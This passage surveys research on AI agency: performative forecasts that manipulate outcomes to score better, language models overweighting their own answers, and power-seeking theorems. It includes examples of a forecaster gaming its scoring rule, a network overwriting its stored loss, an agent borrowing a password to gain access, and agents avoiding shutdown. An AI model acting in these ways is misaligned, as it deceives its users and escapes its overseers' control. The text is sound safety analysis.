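- On simulated robots, with random noise added to their movements or rewards, both summary methods generally beat the Decision Transformer. The new method's advantage was larger on harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid.

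These results support the method where luck matters a lot, but the researchers added the noise to the robot tasks, so the tests don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Consistency guarantees only that the policy achieves what V predicts, which may still be poor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with "stitching", combining the good parts of several mediocre episodes into a better one.

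The method doesn't prevent self-delusion either. In the records, every box the expert opened contains a prize, but a model that picks at random finds one only half the time. This mismatch between the records and the environment violates the first assumption of the proof.

### When an agent forecasts its own next moves

An agent also controls its later actions, but a model may predict them from the behaviour of less skilled agents. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence* and illustrate it with a card game.

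In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose we train a model on players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they need two more diamonds. Those who start with a heart win half the time. If we ask the model for a first move that goes with winning, the probability of a diamond is

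(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

The model starts with a heart two times out of three. When it starts with a diamond, it plays two more and wins, because every recorded win from that opening went that way. It usually avoids this opening, the best one, because it predicts that the rest of the game will go as it did for random players.

Yang and colleagues' summaries could avoid this mistake in principle, since they may contain information about later actions. One value of z could stand for "three diamonds" and have an estimated return of 1.

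Douglas and colleagues study a different remedy, training the model further on its own behaviour. The model plays, and we train it to predict the games it wins. After one round of this training, it always follows a diamond with two more, so a diamond opening now wins every time. When asked again for a winning first move, it plays a diamond half the time. This rises to 2/3 after the next round and 4/5 after the one after that, with the odds of a diamond doubling each round.

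They prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy if the original policy gives every action some chance in every situation. The theorem covers only finite games that end in success or failure, so the optimal policy depends on how we define success. If we define it as a return of exactly 100 in Yang and colleagues' example, more training will never lead the model to the safe action, because that action never returns 100. The model would instead learn to maximize its chance of returning exactly 100, which is the wrong task.

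Further training can also reduce self-delusion, because it shows the model the results of acting without the expert's information. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed each game and were known only to the expert. They measured delusion by how far the model's predictions of whether the lock was open differed from the truth. It fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after training on the model's own games. The model had become much better at recognizing failure, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still lacked the code.

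They also trained a model on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and asked it to win against a random opponent. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of further training. But their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which predicts that incoherence will vanish only in the long run. Still, the experiment doesn't confirm that the model's score improved because it became more coherent.

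Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately leave some of these flaws in place, so that a powerful model misjudges what it can control and is less able to do harm. This safeguard seems fragile, because they also found that further training removes the flaws, and developers routinely use such training to make models more useful.

### Do language models discount their own words?

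Most of this theory concerns models that have only learned to predict recorded data. Today's AI assistants have had a lot of further training, much of it on their own outputs. If this training taught them to treat those outputs as interventions, their own earlier answers shouldn't make them more confident unless they had learned something new.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B with questions about the latitudes of cities. The model chose between two answers, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then chose again. For the second choice, the researchers sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes hid it. The model changed its mind 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the answer was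 visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its mind, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high.

The first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so it should have made no difference. On an easy task, the model usually corrected wrong answers that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it wasn't simply copying. When the researchers said that the first answer came from a different model, seeing it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore did distinguish its own answers from another model's, but it gave its own more weight.

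Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same bias using multiple-choice questions. They presented each of the four options either as the model's own answer or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Across six models, confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

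The researchers presented every option in turn as the model's own answer, so the fact that an option appeared to come from the model was no evidence that it was right. They recommend moving an answer into the user's message before asking a model to assess it. This reduces the bias without retraining, but they tested it only on questions with definite answers.

A model's past mistakes can also lead to new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. The researchers altered the history to include more or fewer wrong totals, and scored each new step separately from the mistakes before it. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no better at resisting this. One explanation is that the models were predicting what usually follows such a history,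 and a record full of errors suggests a careless author. This resembles predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model expects its next moves to come from a less competent agent.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewarded them for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text. But the models didn't refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned, so they may have avoided the problem by ignoring the history. Deleting the history helped other models too.

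Reinforcement learning doesn't always solve the problem. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that language models tend to repeat the most frequent action in their history, even when the history shows another action is better. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but didn't eliminate it. The histories in that test came from random choices, so an action's frequency carried no information about its quality.

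A model can treat its own outputs differently from other text only if it can tell them apart. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models can do this when they are trained further after learning to predict text. Each of five models made more concentrated next-word predictions when reading its own responses than when reading another model's. The original version of one of these models, trained only to predict text, showed no such difference. In another model, the difference first appeared when it learned from example conversations, and grew with later stages of training.

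One of the models could also report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer, by comparing the text with what it had planned to say. So it had the information needed to treat its own words as interventions, but a model can recognize its own words without discounting them as evidence. More concentrated predictions could reflect greater confidence about the world or only about how the model's own text will continue.

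G. and Lindsey used older models and simple prompts, and didn't test models working as agents. An agent's history mixes its own words with web pages, files and messages from other people. Suppose the travel assistant guesses that the Lisbon meeting starts at ten and writes this in its notes. When it reads the notes an hour later, it needs to remember that the time was its own guess, not something the traveller told it.

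## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The travel assistant controls outcomes by making bookings and sending emails. Some researchers hope to make powerful AI safer by building systems that lack such abilities and only make forecasts. But people ask for forecasts in order to act on them, and their actions may change the outcome. The system can then control the outcome, even though it only reports a number.

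Ordinary software already makes forecasts that change what they forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank that charges a customer more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecast can also make itself wrong. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be fastest, so many drivers may take that road that it jams.

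A forecast that influences what it forecasts is a *performative prediction*. Suppose the system reports that an event has probability p, and let f(p) be the event's real chance once people have reacted to the report. A *fixed point* is a report that is accurate after people react to it, so that f(p) = p. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point.

Developers usually train and grade forecasters with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that scores a report against what happened. An honest report gets the best expected score, as long as the report can't affect the event. The rule is strictly proper if only the honest report gets the best expected score. Squared error is one such rule, where a forecaster who reports probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.

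### A false report that scores better than a true one

Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a new theatre will survive its first year, and people buy more tickets when the forecast is favourable. If the AI reports a survival probability of p, the theatre survives with probability q = 0.3 + 0.5p.

1. A report comes true as stated if p = 0.3 + 0.5p. Then 0.5p = 0.3, so the fixed point is p = 0.6.
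2. The expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q − 2pq + p².
3. Replacing q with 0.3 + 0.5p gives 0.3 + 0.5p − 0.6p − p² + p², which is 0.3 − 0.1p.
4. This loss falls as p rises, so the best-scoring report is 1. It raises the theatre's real chance to 0.8, and it is still wrong.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the expected squared error into two parts, which show why the false report scores better. One part is the forecast's inaccuracy, (q − p)². The other is the event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid.

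| Report | Real chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The false report costs 0.04 in accuracy but makes the event more predictable, which saves 0.08.

The theatre's owner might not mind. But if the public is slightly less keen, so that q = 0.2 + 0.5p, the fixed point is 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1p. The best-scoring report is then 0, which cuts the theatre's chance of surviving to 0.2, from 0.4 at the fixed point.

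### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that cases like the theatre are not rare. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point scores worse than some false report. If we draw f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score.

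For questions with two possible outcomes, they prove that if we know a limit on how strongly the forecast can move the event, we can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the best-scoring report as accurate as we like. The proof uses exponential rules. One such rule gives a report p a score of e^(Kp) · (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp) · (1/K − p) if it doesn't, where K sets how steep the rule is. If the event's real chance is q, the expected score is e^(Kp) · (1/K + q − p). When q is fixed, this is highest at p = q, so the rule is proper. In the first theatre example, the expected score is highest at p = 0.6 + 1/K, so with K = 50 the AI reports 0.62 and the real chance is 0.61.

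The drawback is that the penalties for misreporting become very uneven. With K = 50, the rule penalizes the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A system trained this way might never learn to forecast evenly balanced events well. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such strong guarantees has this problem.

Uneven stakes may be tolerable up to a point. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model on news questions under five proper scoring rules. One rule penalizes a small misreport over 1,000 times as heavily at 0.5 as at 0.1. The model trained under that rule forecast better than the untrained model but was the worst calibrated of the five. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 9.5 percentage points on average,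 compared with 4.3 for the model trained under the logarithmic rule. The comparison used only one training run per rule.

Even a rule that produces accurate reports can favour one fixed point over another. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The real chance is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

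so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. Under squared error, the best report is 1, which raises the chance of a run to about 0.95. A steep exponential rule brings the report close to a fixed point, but it pays more for higher ones, so the AI would report about 0.9. The mirror image of that rule would favour 0.1. Both reports are nearly accurate, and the choice between them largely determines whether the bank survives.

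With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. Some error remains possible however weak the forecast's influence is, and it shrinks no faster than in proportion to that influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with a version of squared error. They generated random worlds with five outcomes, in which the probabilities responded linearly to the forecast, and found the best-scoring report in 948 of them. On average, that report was 0.10 away from the real probabilities, about the same distance as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In simulations with two outcomes, large errors could occur even when the forecast had little influence. Because the worlds were invented, we can't infer from these figures how large the errors would be in practice.

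### Objectives that lead to fixed points

The false reports win because the system's choice of p also determines f(p). Suppose the system instead takes the event's current chance as given, reports it, observes the new chance and repeats. If it starts by reporting 1 in the first theatre example, its next reports are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, approaching 0.6.

Researchers call a forecast *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss once we count its influence on those outcomes. For the theatre, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and repeated small corrections both lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. A prediction market also comes close to a fixed point if each trader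 has only a small share of the market.

A fixed point can still be a poor forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that we can always efficiently find forecasts that shape outcomes and still match them, but some of these forecasts explain none of the variation between cases. For example, a forecast might correctly give everyone a 50% chance only because acting on it has made everyone's chance 50%.

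Retraining also doesn't remove the problem of several fixed points. In the bank example, a system that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Having the outcome depend on the starting point is at least better than having the system choose the outcome that suits its score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that separate code choose between fixed points, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

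Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, would remove the choice by having the system report a range. For simple questions where a more optimistic forecast makes the event more likely, the range runs from the event's chance with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the theatre has a 0.4 chance with no forecast and the fixed point is 0.6, the answer would be "0.4 to 0.6". The drawback is that the owner gets a vaguer answer.

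### Forecasts for each possible response

We could also try to remove the forecast's influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking how likely an event would be if the answer had no effect on the world, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. Heitzig objects that the resulting forecast is for the wrong world, since the person asking will read the answer.

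It is more useful to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified Covid example. If the forecaster says that a wave of infections is more likely than not, the government imposes social distancing and the wave doesn't come. Otherwise the government does nothing and the wave comes. No single probability can be right, but the forecaster can say that there will be a wave without distancing and none with it, and both statements are true whatever the government does.

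This works only if the listed responses capture all of the forecast's influence. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) imagines a professor who asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If she goes to one with a poor forecast, the forecast could still lead her to order something cheap.

Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to cheat. Suppose a manager will pick whichever of two projects looks more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the manager picks A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the manager picks B and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast for A because the manager picked B, whose forecast was accurate.

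There are several possible repairs:

- The manager could sometimes pick a project at random, so that every forecast might face a test. But she would have to be willing to pick even a terrible project.
- She could pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for her, but then she has to put a number on everything she cares about.
- Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating the event's unpredictability and subtracting it from the loss, so that only the forecast's inaccuracy counts. In the theatre example, this leaves (0.5p − 0.3)², which is lowest at 0.6. But the estimate requires at least two outcomes observed under the same forecast and the same response, and a theatre has only one first year.

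Hudson's own solution is to make predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its ordinary score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. An easier question raises every predictor's ordinary score equally, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the manager towards one.

Suppose two predictors both report 20% for project A and 25% for B, and the manager goes by the more favourable report for each project. She picks B and both predictors score zero. If one switches to an honest 50% for A, she picks A. The honest predictor's expected error is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and lying together is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the manager picks her preferred option and all the predictors are honest about it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

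In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks with a learning signal that accounted for their influence on which action was chosen. Without competition, their forecasts across all the actions improved at first but then became less accurate, and the user's results stopped improving. Both kept improving with competition, which also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

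The proof assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. It also assumes that each one treats the others' reports as fixed when it considers changing its own. This second assumption may fail for copies of one model. Like the embedded agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies might each expect the other to make the same report. Both would then expect a score of zero whatever they reported, so the competition would give them no reason to be honest.

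### Fitting beliefs to the world

All these repairs aim to stop a forecaster from using influence it has. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) treats this as part of a wider pattern. When a forecaster's beliefs don't match the world, we want it to change its beliefs rather than the world, though either would reduce its error. A forecaster that works this way is a *partial agent*, because it pursues accuracy only by changing its beliefs and treats the outcome as off-limits.

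The theatre example lets us separate the two channels. The loss q − 2pq + p² depends on the report directly and also through q. If we raise p slightly, the loss changes at these rates:

- Holding q fixed: p − 0.6
- Through the report's effect on q: 0.5 − p
- In total: −0.1

A system that follows only the first rate stops at 0.6, where that rate is zero, while one that follows the total continues to 1. Programmers use a *stop-gradient* to block one of these channels during training.

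Demski argues that *supervised learning*, in which a system learns from questions with known answers, tends to produce partial agents without any special effort. Suppose a network could accept a slightly worse score on today's question to make tomorrow's easier. Training adjusts the network after each question, so the adjustment after today's question discourages the manipulation. The adjustment after tomorrow's question reinforces whatever parts of the network produce the easy answer, including parts that had nothing to do with the manipulation. Reinforcement learning differs because it credits actions for rewards that come later.

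In the comments on the post, the researcher Wei Dai objects that this argument only covers manipulation of future questions. A network might also develop a goal of its own, such as lowering the loss value stored in the computer's memory. It would give good answers as long as that was the best way to lower that value, but if it became capable enough, it might overwrite the memory instead. Another commenter finds this unlikely, because such a goal requires a complicated model of the computer, and training would probably find a simpler goal first.

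### When would training use this channel?

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters on 7,076 questions about events that had already happened, showing the model only information from before a cutoff date. No forecast could change these outcomes, so the model could not have earned a better score during training by manipulating them.

But a system trained on past events may later make forecasts that people act on. Hudson lists this as one way manipulation can arise. The system may have learned to report what it expects, or to pick whichever report will score best. These two rules give the same answers on past events, so the training data can't show which one it learned. In the theatre example, the first rule leads to a report of 0.6 and the second to a report of 1.

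Developers can also create the incentive by how they select models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a simple learner two random quantities to predict. A deliberately high prediction for one made the other less random at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This could produce learners that made deliberately high predictions, although the measure of success hadn't changed. Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment solved the problem in this experiment, but it didn't work well in a simulation of recommender systems, which can change what their users like.

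The same thing could happen if a company released several versions of a forecaster and kept the one with the lowest error. In the theatre example, the company would discard the honest version, which has an expected loss of 0.24, and keep the one that always reports 1, which has a loss of 0.20. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose *consequence-invariant* training, in which developers may not select anything based on what happens after release, even when choosing between saved versions of a model. They may add later events to the data for a new model, but only as facts to explain.

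The paper proves that such training rarely produces a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare among all those with a similar loss and training does not favour them. It gives arguments for both assumptions, but nobody has yet tested them on a full-scale system.

### Evidence from systems in use

Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on performative prediction. Much of their best evidence comes from medicine. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Studies of resuscitation have found that such decisions affect survival. A prediction that a patient will soon return to hospital can instead prevent the return, because staff give extra care to patients at high risk.

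In both cases, the hospital's records become misleading. The mortality model looks more accurate than it is, and retraining it on these deaths makes it overestimate the risk for similar patients. The readmission model looks less accurate than it is because the extra care it prompted prevented some readmissions, and retraining can make it underestimate the risk for patients who don't get that care.

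A forecast can become more accurate even if nothing is optimizing it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly played a version of Newcomb's problem against an AI whose prediction never changed. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, players came to two-box more often, which made the prediction more accurate, but when it always predicted one-boxing, its accuracy stayed about the same.

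These findings show that forecasts influence outcomes, but not that any deployed system has learned to exploit its influence. To find out, we would need to know how outcomes change with the forecast, the real-world equivalent of f(p). Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded this by deploying different models and observing the outcomes. Most experiments use invented responses or add them to existing data. Collecting real responses would be expensive and sometimes unethical. For example, a hospital might have to withhold extra care from some high-risk patients to learn what happens without it.

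## Why agents gain from widening their control

An agent that plans several steps ahead can use the influence it has to get more. Suppose a shipping agent wants a parcel to arrive on time. This morning it can't change the parcel's place in the loading queue, but if it gets access to the dispatch system, it can move the parcel up this afternoon. A new tool, permission or ally can also widen an agent's control. A correct partition between what the agent controls and what it merely predicts may therefore soon be out of date, and the agent's own choices can be the cause.

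If the agent looks only one step ahead, it should treat the queue as something to predict, like fog. If it looks two steps ahead, it can already control the queue, because asking for access now lets it move the parcel later. This is consistent with the result that an agent in a Cartesian frame can't gain full control of anything new over time. The frame's rows can be whole plans, and "get access, then move the parcel" was one of the agent's plans from the start.

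### What access is worth

Let an on-time delivery be worth 100. It has a probability of 0.7 without access and 0.95 with it, and access costs 5.

- Without access: 0.7 × 100 = 70
- With access: 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90

Access is worth 25, or 20 after subtracting its cost, so the agent takes it. The agent doesn't have to want access for its own sake, since the whole gain comes from the parcel.

Three kinds of change can reverse the result:

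- **A higher cost.** If access costs 30, taking it yields 65, which is worse than 70.
- **A shorter horizon.** If the agent counts only today's results and the parcel arrives tomorrow, access costs 5 and brings nothing. A longer horizon has the opposite effect. At a cost of 30, access isn't worth buying for one parcel, but it is for two, because 50 − 30 = 20.
- **A goal that doesn't depend on the delivery.** An agent that only has to fill in the customs form correctly would lose 5 by taking access.

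Even a forecasting goal can depend on the delivery, which is easy to overlook. An agent scored on how accurately it forecasts the arrival can improve its score by making the arrival more predictable, as the AI that forecast the theatre's survival could. With access, the delivery agent's expected squared error falls from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

As with the Lisbon meeting, the calculation doesn't include whether the agent has permission. If the agent could borrow a colleague's password at a cost of 1, it would gain 24 instead of 20, unless its goal or rules counted against using it.

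### One outcome against three

Instrumental convergence implies that cases like this are common across very different goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the superintelligent AI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to driving, where people have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of means that serve many goals includes survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Others have added power to the list.

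The simplest argument for the claim is based on counting outcomes. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, where it can choose among three. We don't know its goal, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4.

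If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome on the left is worth 1/2 on average and the best of the three on the right is worth 3/4. The extra options therefore add 1/4 on average.

The argument holds only if the agent can choose among the three outcomes. If chance picks one instead, going right is better only half the time with these evenly spread values. The outcomes must also differ in ways that matter to the agent. If they always have equal value, the probability again falls to 1/2.

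Going right must also be free. If it costs c, the probability that it is still the better choice is

3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

With a penalty of 0.25, this probability is almost exactly 1/2, so a moderate penalty can cancel the tendency to keep options open even for an agent with a random goal.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the counting argument into a theorem about Markov decision processes. The agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An *optimal policy* earns the most reward possible.

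They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. E averages over a range of possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

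For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A shutdown state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two draws.

According to the theorem, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, but "most" has a special meaning here. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. One action *tends to be optimal* over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the other.

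The theorem also requires a symmetry, which is a way of swapping pairs of states that turns everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. The agent must have no other route to the states on either side. Going right then tends to be optimal at every discount rate. If going right also offers something extra that is uniquely best for some reward function, the tendency is strict for some sets of reassignments.

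The proof pairs reward functions. Whenever a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards gives one that favours going right. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so the functions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

A second result needs less symmetry, but it assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters. Shutdown is one state in which the agent stays forever. If it could instead stay forever in at least two other states, avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

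An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one example, the first action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the second to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second state gives access to fewer final outcomes, but the second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

The theorem also gives every reassignment equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking.

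### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches similar conclusions without assuming that the agent collects rewards step by step. It covers any finite series of choices and chance events and assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent's goal is random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no goal is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

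One option gives more power than another, in Tarsney's sense, if it allows every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, plus others. A random agent is more likely to choose the option that gives more power. If that option extends the range of available distributions in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even accept a small risk to get it.

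Survival usually fits this pattern because a surviving agent can still act, and it could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing. Free information fits it too, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, which can make the ranking fail. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each power for two agents, one that dislikes a single outcome and gives the others a utility of 1, and one that wants a single outcome and gives the others a utility of 0.

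| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the worst case, and the second wants a better chance of the best case. We can't predict which power an unknown agent would choose unless we know which kind of goal is more common. Tarsney proves that, without knowing this, no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what random agents will choose.

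Suppose the shipping agent can have either an alarm that prevents lost parcels or a priority slot that gets one parcel a day to its destination early. Which one gives it more power depends on whether it is trying to avoid complaints or win a prize for speed.

Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would appeal to an agent with almost any goal, unless gaining it required great sacrifice or the agent already expected to do very well without it. The theory predicts much less in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

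More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each go along with anyone who suggested different toppings, so each has complete power over the order. In the loading queue, however, moving one parcel up moves others down. If two agents with access to the queue want the same place on the last van, at most one can guarantee an on-time delivery.

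### Useful to have, likely to be sought

An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because having it would help. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

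Power is always worth having under some definitions, such as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up. Gallow replies that free birthday candles are always worth having in the same sense, and nobody predicts that AI systems will collect them. Power in the sense of having more options isn't always useful, because choosing among many options takes effort and having more than others can cause resentment.

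Gallow finds that agents with randomly drawn desires lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires and towards having more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to keep present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or gathering resources.

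Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The first claim therefore doesn't establish the second. Most people who pursue money or influence don't want to rule the world, so the second doesn't establish the third either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may still care somewhat about people elsewhere, and so not destroy every rival.

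Proponents have a good reply to the objection about costs. They only need to show that gaining power will sometimes be worth it, as it is for the shipping agent when access costs 5 but not when it costs 30. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. But this reply supports the second claim better than the third, because a gain of 20 on a parcel is weak evidence about whether an agent would disempower anyone.

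### Does counting outcomes mean anything?

Thorstad also challenges the counting argument itself. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave once it enters. Inside, it can move freely among harmless activities, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. By the counting argument's reasoning, we could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland.

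One could reply that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad agrees, but points out that the number of states outside shutdown then doesn't prove anything by itself either.

This objection is strong against raw counts of outcomes, but weaker against counts that include only differences that matter to real goals. Counting one sheep or another makes no difference to whether a parcel arrives, a disease is cured or a company makes money, while access to the outside world affects all three. A defender of convergence can therefore keep the argument by counting only the differences that are likely to matter. But this requires some knowledge of those goals, and the argument was supposed to work without it.

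Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a shuffled version of them. Someone choosing between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her could have had the opposite values only in a very weak sense. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most shuffled versions of the person's values would favor a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

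Gallow accepts that his results depend heavily on how we assign probabilities to desires. In a discussion with critics, he identifies this as the place to object and asks what distribution they would use instead. For a trained system, that distribution has to be based on how training produces goals.

### Trained systems

The counting argument applies even if training and the goal it produces are imperfect. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

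In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them, and surviving to eat one of the fruits is best in the other four. A player that picked an outcome at random would also survive two times in three. A player that always chooses death, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

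Retargetability also depends on skill. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm never left the first room, so no reward could direct it to anything outside. An algorithm that explores better can be directed to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to produce stronger tendencies to seek power, because these methods are useful partly for their ability to pursue many different tasks.

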